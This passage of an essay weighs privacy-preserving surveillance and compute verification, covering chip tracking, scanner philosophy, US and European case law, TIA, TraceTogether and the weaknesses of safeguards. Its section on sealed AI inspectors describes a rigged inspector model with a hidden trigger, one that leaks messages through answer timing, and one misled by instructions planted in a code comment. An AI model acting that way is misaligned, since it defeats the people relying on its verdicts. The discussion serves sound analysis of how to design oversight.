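Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Inspectors would record where each chip went and check that it stayed there. New chips could also help prove their location by responding to signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine respond in its place. Tracking would also miss chips that left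 the factory before it began, unless their owners declared them or investigators found them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialized AI chips and leaves open whether people could use ordinary processors or gaming hardware to break an agreement.

Cheats could also rent chips openly. If a customer buys 4 × 10²⁴ operations from each of three cloud companies, each company sees a total below the threshold, but the customer has used 1.2 × 10²⁵. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud companies share information to catch this. Secure multiparty computation could add up a customer's purchases while hiding each company's figure from the others. It wouldn't catch a customer who bought through three shell companies unless somebody found out who owned them.

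### Sealed AI inspectors

Some rules are too vague to turn into equations. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care to stop its model from helping with bioweapons, an inspector has to read and understand code, test results and internal discussions. A human inspector would still know the developer's secrets afterwards. An AI inspector could read the same files, and its operators could then erase it.

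Scher and Thiergart suggest that a "mutually trusted AI system" could evaluate models in this way, though they say it depends on favorable developments in AI. An inspection might work like this:

1. Both sides agree on the inspector model, the question and the permitted answers, such as "complied", "violated" and "unclear".
2. They load the inspector into a sealed data center and check its fingerprint.
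3. The host supplies its files, which have to match commitments it made earlier.
4. The inspector studies the files and gives one of the three answers. The operators erase everything else.

An answer chosen from three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A thousand inspections would therefore reveal no more than 200 bytes, far too little to smuggle out 810 gigabytes of weights. But even one answer can be sensitive if the question is about something like a military weakness, so the host needs a veto over the questions. The answer should also arrive at a fixed time, because a rigged inspector could otherwise send a message through the timing of its answer.

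Neither side would want to rely on an inspector that the other had built, and testing might miss a hidden trigger phrase, as it might with the message classifier. The two sides could choose a model with public weights instead, but the host could test files on its own copy until it found some that fooled the model. The host might even hide instructions to the inspector in a code comment.

Alternatively, each side could supply an AI model as an inspector, and both would accept a verdict only when the two models agreed. A rigged inspector could then block a verdict but couldn't produce one alone. The two models might still make the same mistakes, especially if their training data included much of the same public text. Both sides could plant violations in mock laboratories to measure the error rate, but these tests would cover only the kinds of cheating the testers had thought of.

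The inspector also can't explain its verdict without revealing some of what it read. A state accused of a violation could deny it, and other governments would have no evidence to examine. They would probably want a human inspection before imposing sanctions, so an AI inspector may be most useful for deciding which sites people should visit.

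## Is anyone's privacy lost if only the guilty are revealed?

Suppose engineers built a perfect scanner. It would check every message in a country and show officials the real plots to commit mass murder, and nothing else. It would never make a mistake, and nobody could break into it. An argument that it would wrong no innocent person runs like this:

1. People lose privacy only when someone learns something about them.
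2. Nobody would learn anything about an innocent person from the scanner.
3. The scanner would not harm innocent people in any other way.
4. So it would not wrong them.

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, defended a similar view in the *Washington Post* in 2005. He argued that letting a computer sift intercepted messages keeps most of them from human readers, and that this doesn't invade privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being". In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, he distinguishes two reasons for hiding something. People may fear that others will use the information against them, or just dislike being seen. For example, a woman might be upset that a stranger in a remote country had looked at nude photographs of her before destroying them, even if this had no practical consequences. The perfect scanner seems to protect both interests, because no official ever sees an innocent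 person's messages.

Officials would still learn something about every innocent person. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) point out in *When PETs misbehave* that if a scanner works and reports nothing, the government can infer that there was nothing illegal to find. For a very rare crime, this is hardly any information. If 100 people in a country of 300 million are plotting, officials can already be almost certain that a given citizen isn't one of them. A clean result adds about half a millionth of a bit, where one bit is the information gained from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. Officials would learn much more from a clean result if the scanner looked for something common, such as drug use.

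### The unread diary

After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, people disagreed about whether American and British agencies had invaded the privacy of millions whose messages they had collected but never read. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, compares such collection to leaving a diary in a café and finding it half an hour later with a stranger who has kept it safe and hasn't opened it. Macnish concludes that the owner lost control of the diary but no privacy, because privacy is lost only when someone actually accesses the information.

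This account supports the scanner, but it needs a definition of a reader. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, distinguish weak access, in which a system merely acquires information, from strong access, in which an observer understands it or is conscious of it. A program that adds up word weights has only weak access. A language model that can tell a thriller from a confession may understand what it reads. If understanding is enough, the model would diminish people's privacy even if no human saw the text. Better AI would then reduce false alarms but also undermine the claim that nobody is reading.

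A defender could reply that a model that forgets each message immediately can't repeat what it read or treat anyone differently later. That seems to address most of what people fear about having their messages read, but it is less convincing for people who want part of their lives to be unobserved.

Other philosophers define privacy as control over who knows what about you. On the usual version, you lose privacy once you can no longer decide whether others get the information, so a compulsory scanner would reduce everyone's privacy. Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, finds this implausible in cases like the unread diary and proposes a different kind of control. You keep your privacy as long as any information that reaches others comes from you in the right way, as when you freely tell a friend a secret, so you lose none if no information reaches anyone. On this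 version, innocent people would lose almost no privacy to the perfect scanner.

Macnish and Menges both accept that collecting data can do harm even if no one reads it. In another version of Macnish's story, the stranger hasn't read the diary but pretends to have, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. The owner has lost no privacy but is still in serious trouble. Whoever holds the diary also stands to gain from opening it, while the owner would be the one harmed. Menges adds that citizens need protection from the power such data gives a government. These objections to the claim that the scanner would do no other harm apply whichever definition of privacy is correct.

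### Does a scanner break the rules for sharing information?

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of particular settings. A patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with an employer. On this view it isn't enough to ask whether someone got access. It also matters who sent what to whom, about whom, and under what rule. Here is how a wiretap compares with the perfect scanner:

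| | Wiretap | Perfect scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the information is about | A suspect | Everyone |
| Who sends it | A phone company | Each person's phone |
| Who receives it | The police | The police |
| What they receive | Whole conversations | Plots, or the fact that there is no plot |
| Under what rule | A judge's warrant | Automatically |

Much less information flows from the scanner, but nobody needs a warrant to get it. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider therefore argue that client-side scanning violates privacy on its face, even if the cryptography is flawless. They accept that a new practice can break an old norm and still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Preventing mass murder is clearly one purpose of policing.

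The result depends heavily on which familiar setting we compare scanning to. Scanning messages breaks a strong norm if it is like opening letters, but follows an accepted one if it is like airport screening, where everyone goes through the detector without being under suspicion. Diamantis worries in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that this flexibility would favor companies in court, because they can afford to argue for the comparison that suits them. A government defending its scanner would have the same advantage.

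The airport comparison also helps answer the complaint that scanning everyone treats everyone as a suspect. Hadjimatheou, in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, argues that untargeted surveillance often treats people less like suspects than targeted surveillance does, because it singles nobody out. But Hadjimatheou thinks untargeted surveillance is best suited to enforcing the rules of a particular activity or institution, such as flying, and that targeted methods are usually better for enforcing criminal law. The comparison is also weaker for scanning communications, because people can hardly avoid communicating the way they can avoid flying.

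### Living at someone's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports an objection even to a scanner that never exposes an innocent person. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you. In his standard example, a slave with a kindly master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could begin at any time. People under a perfect scanner would stand in a similar relation to whoever could change its search rule. An update could make the scanner search for illegal strikes and expose union organizers overnight, so organizers might be careful not to annoy whoever could issue it. Simpson (2018) likewise argues that the key issue with mass surveillance is the centralization of power and its effect on freedom, rather than a trade-off between privacy and security.

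Defenders of the scanner can answer in Pettit's terms. Every state has police and soldiers it could turn against the public, but Pettit doesn't conclude that every state dominates its citizens. In his view, power doesn't dominate people if they share control over it and can contest how officials use it. Someone who can kill a whole city with a homemade weapon has uncontrolled power over everyone who lives there. A scanner under real public control might therefore reduce domination overall.

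I think the answer depends on how many people would have to cooperate to abuse the system. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 189,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. Its leaders had to recruit and pay them all, and any of them could refuse an order or warn a friend. By contrast, a handful of engineers might be able to change a search rule. Dividing that power among independent bodies would help, but only if they stay independent when the government most wants to change the rule.

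### Chilling effects

Snowden's disclosures gave researchers a chance to measure how much people censor themselves when they think someone is watching, because millions of people suddenly learned about surveillance that had been going on for years.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. Monthly views had risen to about 3.0 million just before the disclosures in June 2013, fell to 2.2 million within two months, and were still below 2.5 million over a year later. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have raised the earlier figure, so part of the drop could be a return to normal. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Searches for terms that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the American government also fell, though by a much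 smaller proportion.

In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a randomly chosen group that the government monitors the internet. She then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes and asked whether they would comment on or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they considered surveillance justified and thought they held a minority opinion. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

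Evidence on the effects of surveillance is mixed. Sören Preibusch found in 2015 that Snowden's disclosures had hardly changed how people protected their privacy online. But some effects can last for decades. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighboring East German counties on either side of district borders, with different numbers of Stasi informers. People in the more heavily watched counties still trusted others less long after the Stasi had gone.

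None of these studies tested a system that hides innocent messages from everyone. People who believed such a system worked perfectly would have no reason to censor themselves, so the chilling effect might be much smaller. But those with the most reason to distrust the government would be the least likely to believe it. Researchers could test this by describing different scanners, including one with cryptographic proofs, to randomly assigned groups and comparing what people were willing to write.

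### Room to break bad laws

Without monitoring, people also have room to try out opinions and ways of living that others condemn, and sometimes the law is wrong to forbid them. Schneier on Security's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) argues that with today's surveillance, the United States would have enforced Prohibition far more effectively in the 1920s. Secret bars could not have stayed secret, fewer people would have questioned the ban, and it might still be in force.

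*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes a fictional machine, the Watcher, that reports almost every crime. Some characters want to leave a little room for lawbreaking by having it detect only one crime in three. But nobody wants to explain the random selection to victims, and nobody can predict which laws later generations will regret. In the story, publishing offenders' names makes the public more punitive, although many people had expected perfect detection to make lawmakers repeal harsh laws.

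The best reply is that a search for mass murderers leaves this room intact. TeachPrivacy suggests that people resented one automated enforcement program because it efficiently enforced rules that many broke, but hardly anyone plans a massacre, and it is hard to imagine a future generation deciding that massacres should have been legal. The objection is therefore weak against the narrow scanner, though it is a strong reason not to expand the scanner in almost any way.

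### The American rule for sniffer dogs

American constitutional law comes close to endorsing the argument for the perfect scanner. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that having a trained dog sniff luggage isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment. The sniff reveals only whether the bag contains illegal drugs. (Place won his case anyway, because agents had held his luggage for 90 minutes.)

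In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company found white powder in a damaged package, and a federal agent tested a trace of it for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the test wasn't a search, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) extended the rule to a drug-sniffing dog that police walked around a car during a stop for speeding.

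Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Jacobsen*, warned that under this reasoning, if someone invented a device that detected cocaine through walls, police could constitutionally drive through a neighborhood and check every house.

*Florida v. Jardines* (2013) set a limit at the home, holding five to four that police carried out a search when they took a drug dog onto a man's front porch. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that visitors have implied permission to walk up and knock, but not to bring a dog to look for evidence. Three of the five justices in the majority would also have relied on privacy. Because the main opinion depends on the officers' physical intrusion, it leaves the question raised by Brennan's device largely unresolved.

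Scholars have long debated whether the law could treat software that detects only illegal material like a drug-sniffing dog. In *Code* (1999), Lawrence Lessig imagined a government program that spreads from computer to computer looking for a stolen document and deletes itself wherever it finds nothing. Lessig thought the Constitution didn't clearly settle whether this search was allowed. When it was written, even a fruitless search meant strangers going through someone's house. The program wouldn't violate the Fourth Amendment if the amendment protects people only from that burden, but it might if the amendment also protects their dignity or limits the government's power.

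Orin Kerr argued in 2005 that a computer search happens when data is exposed to a human observer. On that view, a scanner would not search the files it never shows to anyone. But in *United States v. Crist* (2008), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that police had searched a hard drive by computing hashes of its files and comparing them with hashes of known abuse images.

A message about a plot also differs from a bag of cocaine because possessing cocaine is itself a crime, whereas a plotter or a novelist could write the same sentence about a pathogen. A court could reply that agreeing to commit murder is a crime too, so nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding a real agreement. That reply works only if the scanner can identify real agreements, and it doesn't cover someone who plans alone and hasn't yet broken any law.

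A scanner on someone's phone raises a further problem because it runs on that person's own property. If the government forced companies to install one, a court might compare it to the dog on the porch. In Judicature's *You Are Being Scanned*, one speaker calls Apple's plan a significant break with what people understand as private. Another answers that people misunderstand how private their data already is. American courts often ask what privacy people can reasonably expect, so each scanner the public gets used to could make the next one easier to defend.

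The Supreme Court's June 2026 geofence ruling makes it harder to defend a search as too small to matter. The government argued that two hours of location data was much less than the Court had protected before. According to the UNC School of Government, the majority answered that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". But the police in that case received an innocent-looking person's movements in readable form, so the ruling doesn't decide whether a scanner that reveals only plots is a search.

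### The European approach

European courts tend to treat the checking itself as an interference with privacy and then ask whether the state can justify it. The clearest contrast with *Place* comes from Germany, where police used cameras to compare passing license plates with lists of wanted vehicles and immediately deleted the plates that didn't match. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this didn't interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates produced no match. In 2018 it reversed that ruling, reasoning that the police had deliberately checked every driver and so had interfered with every driver's rights, however briefly they kept the data.

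An interference with privacy can still be lawful if it has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards, which Britain's system lacked. The court also said that collecting messages and immediately discarding them is not a particularly serious interference, but that it becomes more serious when officials select and examine messages. That reasoning would favor a scanner that discards nearly everything.

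Encryption raises a separate problem. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Telegram user went to the European Court of Human Rights to challenge a Russian law that required messaging services to store users' communications and help the security services decrypt them. The law applied to Telegram because Russia had listed it as an "internet communication organiser" in 2017 (van ’t Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024). The security services wanted to read the messages of six terrorism suspects, but Telegram said it could not help without weakening encryption for everyone. The court held that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate. It also treated storing the data as an interference whether or not anyone looked at it, which is hard to reconcile with Macnish's account of privacy.

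Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) reads the judgment as a message to other European governments that are considering backdoors. A scanner that left the encryption intact might avoid this objection but would still have to meet the court's demand for safeguards. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that two days after that judgment, in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, the court found another violation in a case about retaining communications data. In May 2024 the court also ruled against Poland's system of secret surveillance.

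The European Union's top court, the Court of Justice, has dealt more directly with automated analysis. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that a state may automatically analyze everyone's traffic and location data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or independent body must be able to review the decision, and a person must check any match before officials act on it.

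That ruling didn't cover the content of messages. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice said that giving authorities general access to content compromises the essence of the right to privacy, and European law doesn't allow a government to weigh the essence of a right against other goals. It's unclear whether an encrypted scanner gives authorities "access" to the messages it clears. If it does, a government may be unable to justify the scanner by the attacks it could prevent.

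The same court has shown some willingness to take technical design into account. In April 2024 it let French authorities use internet addresses to identify people who shared pirated files. One condition was that companies keep those addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody could use them to reconstruct a person's private life.

### When the scanner makes mistakes

A false alarm undermines the original argument on every account of privacy, because an official then reads an innocent person's messages. False alarms also spread the burden of everyone's safety unevenly. A perfect scanner would protect the same people who accept its monitoring, whereas an imperfect one still protects everyone but intrudes mostly on virologists and crime writers.

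American law has partly ignored this problem for drug-sniffing dogs. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog a legal fiction and cited research in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5 and 60 percent of the time. The majority did not think error rates affected whether a sniff is a search. They matter more when police rely on an alert to open a bag. A flag alone from the imaginary classifier, which flagged one plotter for every 3,000 innocent people it flagged, would fall far short of any ordinary idea of probable cause.

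In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice considered the error rate of automated screening of airline passengers. At least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The court allowed screening to continue with tighter limits and human review, but ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human oversight. It also worried that people could not effectively challenge a decision if nobody could explain why the program had flagged them, a problem that a message classifier built on a large neural network would share.

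### Does a catastrophic threat change what is proportionate?

Proportionality means weighing the harm a measure does against the harm it prevents, so a larger threat can justify a larger intrusion. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and a scanner would halve that chance. The scanner would save an average of 500 lives a year. If officials had to read the messages of 300,000 innocent people a year, they would read 600 people's messages for each life saved, which many people would accept. If the chance of an attack were one in 100,000, they would read 60,000 people's messages for each life saved. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the true chance, or whether either is near it.

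A calculation like this can also justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. E-International Relations sets out tests for surveillance, borrowed from just war theory, that guard against this. The cause must be just, and the measure must also be necessary and have a chance of success. A scanner that careful plotters could evade by meeting in person might fail the last test, however many lives were at stake, and one that did no better than screening DNA orders might fail the necessity test.

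Courts have dealt with the problem mainly by asking for evidence of a particular danger. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks that checked every driver for drugs, but said the Constitution would almost certainly permit a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. The European requirement of a present or foreseeable threat is similar. Under either approach, a government could much more easily justify scanning for a week after a credible warning than scanning permanently in case someone invents a terrible weapon.

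If the law forbade permanent scanning but allowed it in emergencies, the government would have a reason to install a scanner in advance and leave it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". In Pettit's terms, everyone would already be at the mercy of whoever could switch it on.

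## Who controls what the system looks for?

Changing what a working scanner looks for is easier to hide than switching on a dormant one, which would at least be visible. Homomorphic encryption prevents the operator from reading messages, but a search rule can still be applied to them. Scoring messages for talk of detonators takes the same arithmetic and computing time as scoring them for talk of labor strikes.

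If the rule is encrypted too, outsiders can't tell when someone replaces it, because all encrypted rules look equally random. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the system is running an approved rule, but this safeguard depends on who approves the rules. Several other people also gain power over the system.

| Role | How someone in that role could abuse it |
| --- | --- |
| Writing the search rule | Add union organizers to the targets |
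| Holding the decryption keys | Read more than the agreed result |
| Updating the software | Send one journalist's phone a different rule |
| Supplying official records | Cancel a critic's research license, so that ordinary laboratory work sets off an alarm |

The last role is easy to overlook. Narula (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs still need an authority to supply the data, such as a government that says who is a citizen. If the scanner ignored licensed researchers, every proof about the critic's alarm would be valid.

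In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argues that cryptography is political because it "rearranges power". One example is identity-based encryption, which lets people send encrypted mail to an address without first looking up a key. An authority issues everyone's secret key and can therefore read everyone's mail. Research papers call this authority the "private key generator", which makes a powerful institution sound like software. Rogaway accepts that designers can split the authority's master key, and that ordinary encryption tends to help ordinary people because it is cheap and easy to share. His claim is that a design tends to favor some people over others. By the same reasoning, a scanner with a central search rule tends to favor whoever writes the rule.

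The fear that officials would aim such a scanner at dissidents has a basis in history. Rogaway notes that most of the people the FBI watched for political reasons under J. Edgar Hoover were doing nothing illegal. The bureau used recordings of Martin Luther King Jr. to try to make him kill himself.

### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an office to develop software that would find terrorists by linking scattered records. Its central project was Total Information Awareness (TIA).

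DARPA paid for privacy research alongside the search tools. Teresa Lunt's team at the research company PARC worked on a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between analysts and a database, hide names, and log every query. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes similar ideas, including "selective revelation", which would require analysts to get further permission before seeing more details.

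These plans reassured few people. The columnist William Safire called TIA a "super-snoop's dream", and in January 2003 Congress banned its use against Americans and demanded a report within 90 days, according to the ACLU (2003). In the report, DARPA said it tested the tools only on lawfully obtained intelligence and invented data. It also changed "Total" in the program's name to "Terrorism", because the old name had made some people think of dossiers on citizens.

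The digital rights group EFF (2003) accused DARPA of paying "lip service" to privacy while experimenting with real data about Americans. Both accounts could be true, since lawfully collected intelligence can include data about Americans. Another group, EPIC, obtained a document in which DARPA discussed Acxiom, a commercial data broker, as a possible source.

Congress closed the office in September 2003. The privacy research ended, but a classified annex to the budget let work on some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that two central parts of TIA had moved, under new names, to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA).

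TIA is weak evidence of function creep because Congress had authorized the surviving work. It is better evidence that a government can keep search tools and drop the privacy protections. The privacy appliance was a separate project with its own budget, and the search tools worked without it. The public could also no longer see much of the work. In March 2003, the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* suggested that Congress might monitor how DARPA collaborated with police and intelligence agencies, but by the end of the year much of that collaboration was secret.

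### TraceTogether

Singapore is a clearer case of function creep. In March 2020 its government released TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near each other so that health officials could trace coronavirus infections. Phones exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth, and only the health ministry had the key that linked the codes to people. Each phone kept its own log, which its owner uploaded after testing positive. Ministers said officials would use the data only for contact tracing.

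In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also demand the data, under a general law on criminal investigations. Almost 80 percent of residents were using the app or a small device that did the same job. The police had already used this power once, in a murder case. The minister who had given the earlier assurance said he had not thought of that law when he gave it. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime.

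The police already had a general power to demand evidence, and it applied to the new data as soon as the data existed. Nobody broke the encryption, and perhaps nobody set out to deceive the public. The case shows how easily a second use can begin, but the eventual limits were fairly strict, so it does not show that such use must keep growing.

Many other countries used a design that gave the authorities much less to ask for. European researchers had proposed a version called DP-3T, and Apple and Google built a similar one into their phones in 2020:

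1. Each phone generates random codes, changes them every 10 to 20 minutes, and broadcasts them.
2. Nearby phones store the codes they hear for about two weeks.
3. Someone who tests positive can choose to upload the keys that generated their own codes.
4. Every phone downloads those keys and checks its own log for matches.

A police officer who demanded the server's data would get a list of random keys with no record of who had met whom. Germany's official app used this design, but police in Mainz obtained contact details from Luca, a separate app for checking in at restaurants. They were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall, and the law forbade using the data this way. The official app's design would have protected people even from police who ignored the law.

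This design suits an epidemic much better than a search for murderers. It works because people want to know whether they have been exposed, so the result can stay on their own phones, whereas a plotter's result would have to be sent to somebody else.

The phone-based design also moved power to Apple and Google. France wanted a central system and asked Apple to relax its limits on Bluetooth, but Apple refused. The refusal may have been good for privacy, but two unelected companies were deciding what a government's app could do.

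### Drexler's design

Drexler sketches a system for finding people who are planning hijackings, bombings or biological attacks while "reliably precluding mass surveillance":

1. AI systems inside a secure boundary get access to rich sources of information.
2. They can follow any clue but can report only specific facts that identify a threat.
3. Human investigators can ask only permitted questions about a particular case.
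4. The system limits the number and scope of those questions.
5. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena would.
6. Decision-makers receive only what they need in order to act.

Suppose the AI detects that someone has bought laboratory equipment, asked a chatbot about viruses, and written about wanting revenge on the world. It reports the person's name and the label "biological threat". Investigators ask about that person's recent DNA orders, find a suspicious one, and use it to get permission to read the person's messages.

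The second step is the hardest to secure. Picking out one person among 300 million takes 29 bits, so a filter could block any report longer than 29 bits plus a label. That would stop the AI from copying messages into its reports, but it wouldn't stop the AI from naming a union leader instead of a plotter. Whoever trained the AI decided what "biological threat" means in practice. Investigators could discover the mistake in the later steps if they were willing to look for it.

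### What defeats each safeguard

**Keys split among rival bodies.** Drexler would make sensitive actions depend on several parties. Suppose three of five bodies must agree, and each independently approves an abusive request one time in five. A single request then has about a 6 percent chance of succeeding, but a government that makes 20 such requests has about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one through. If one party appoints all five bodies, their decisions may not be independent.

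Judges may not refuse many requests either. From 1979 to 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That exaggerates how compliant the court was, because the government often changes or withdraws weak applications before a ruling. The court said that almost a quarter of the applications it received in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially. Giving a key to the opposition would put a real rival in a position to refuse, but that rival could also block a justified search.

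A query budget, which limits the number of questions investigators can ask, can prevent mass surveillance only if it also limits how many people the answers cover. Otherwise, investigators could use a single question to identify everyone who attended a protest. A limit of 1,000 people a year would protect almost everyone in a country of 300 million, but a government could still watch every member of the US Congress and more than 400 journalists.

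A small budget also works poorly when plotters are so rare. The imaginary classifier described earlier flagged 99 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. If investigators chose 1,000 of the people flagged at random, they would have about a 28 percent chance of including even one plotter. A budget large enough to find most of the plotters would expose a great many innocent people, unless the classifier became far more accurate.

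**Time limits.** Drexler suggests letting investigators see recent data while sealing older records. But nobody can prove they have deleted data, because they may have another copy. Legal deadlines also tend to be extended. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which later became the basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020.

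Publishing the system's code and proving that it is running helps only if somebody competent reads the code. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone had spent about two years earning its maintainer's trust, then hid part of the backdoor in the packaged release. Freund noticed because logging in took half a second longer than usual. A proof that a machine was running the official release would still have been valid, because the backdoor was part of that release.

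**Independent audit.** Auditors depend on what an agency tells them. In 2009 the surveillance court learned that the NSA had been comparing new phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The agency had misdescribed the list to the court for more than two years. If the NSA had needed to prove cryptographically that every number on the list had an approval, the first check would have failed. The proof would not have exposed a second, unreported list.

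**Revocable permission.** Overseers who discover abuse could withdraw their part of the key and stop further searches, but officials would still know what they had already learned. Many overseers would hesitate because they could be blamed for the next attack. A permission that expires unless several bodies actively renew it avoids some of that pressure, though renewal can become routine, as it did under Section 215.

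**Devices that anyone can verify.** Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin warned in April 2025 that insiders may abuse central data stores and that a change of regime could alter overnight how governments use data, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls for stronger privacy protections*. He recommended zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption and obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. In an essay that September, he argued for open hardware and software, so that people could check a device's chips as well as its code. He suggested letting members of the public pick some of the monitoring devices in public places at random and take them apart.

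Random inspection works well against widespread tampering, just as randomly chosen proofs would expose an AI developer who often used an undeclared model. But if a government has altered the phones of ten journalists among 300 million people, 300 inspections have only about a one-in-100,000 chance of finding one. The journalists would need a way to inspect their own phones without destroying them, and very small changes to a chip are hard to see. An open device also would not prevent a new government from publicly changing the search rule with majority support.

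These safeguards have different weaknesses, so a combination would be harder to defeat than any one of them. An official who gained control of the key holders might still exceed the query budget and alert the auditors. But a government that can appoint the key holders, raise the budget and replace the auditors could defeat all three.

### Who oversees the overseers?

Trask and colleagues use the term "recursive oversight problem" for the need to check on each overseer in turn. According to DARPA, the board that supervised TIA consisted of senior officials from the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. A separate committee of outside experts could only advise.

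Cryptography can shorten the chain. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that an auditor could run agreed tests on a system and learn only the results. The auditor then has no secrets to misuse. If the results come with public proofs, like those proposed for secret court orders, anyone can check them, and a small organization can audit a powerful one.

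That works for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an agency ran the approved rule. But someone still has to judge whether the rule should cover a violent protest group. A sealed AI inspector could make that judgment without later revealing what it saw, but people would then need to oversee whoever trained it. Nielsen, who hopes for surveillance that protects liberty, is still "extremely uneasy" about how much power technical solutions give to the people who can build them.

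Oversight may depend on people outside the system. In 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and exposed the bureau's surveillance of dissenters. No official overseer had exposed it. Rogaway thinks that today's surveillance would have led to their prompt arrest, and that they would therefore never have tried. A scanner that looked only for mass murder would have ignored them, but the FBI would have had a strong motive to make it look for burglars too.

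### Does privacy technology make surveillance easier to accept?

In a 2014 interview, Dan Kaufman, a DARPA official, imagined that organizations would collect everyone's data in encrypted form. An agency would get a court's approval for search terms, and the computer would return only the number of matches, such as 12. The agency and the court would then each turn a key to reveal the 12 names.

Rogaway calls this "utter nonsense", partly because Kaufman doesn't explain who holds which key and which data. That technical complaint looks weaker now, because Segal and colleagues specify who holds the keys for their intersection warrants, which also reveal a count before any names. Rogaway also doubted that fully homomorphic encryption would ever be useful, years before Apple began using homomorphic encryption on iPhones.

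The political complaint is harder to answer. Rogaway argues that talk of such systems lets officials sound friendly to privacy while they go on collecting data, and keeps cryptographers busy with projects that don't threaten anyone in power. He makes a similar criticism of differential privacy, whose usual form trusts the database owner and treats the people who query it as the threat. When he raised this with Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, Mironov replied that people can also keep their own data and compute the answers together. Rogaway expects organizations to choose central collection anyway, because it is efficient and they want the data. On this view, the better question is whether anyone should collect the data at all. In *Cryptography and Collective Power*, Rosenbloom develops this argument by examining how cryptography has both helped and hindered grassroots organizers.

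Drexler, by contrast, expects surveillance to grow, because sensors are spreading and new weapons will increase the demand for monitoring. The trend, he writes, "seems unstoppable". If so, refusing to design better systems would mean that worse ones are built instead. Nielsen adds that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, given how much they know, so large stores of data don't always lead to Stasi-like abuse. But much of the harm from surveillance may be hard for outsiders to see.

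Total Information Awareness (TIA) supports the objection, since DARPA advertised privacy research that later disappeared while some of the search tools survived. Contact tracing supports the reply, since governments were going to trace contacts during the pandemic anyway, and the design that matched contacts on users' phones gave them far less information than TraceTogether did. That protection lasted because officials never had a readable central record to repurpose.

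The reply is also more convincing when a private search replaces an existing one. Police already use tower dumps, and an intersection warrant would show them fewer people's numbers. By contrast, a compulsory scanner for encrypted messages would add monitoring that no EU law currently requires. The claim that such monitoring is coming anyway is a prediction, and opponents in Europe have so far prevented a scanning requirement.
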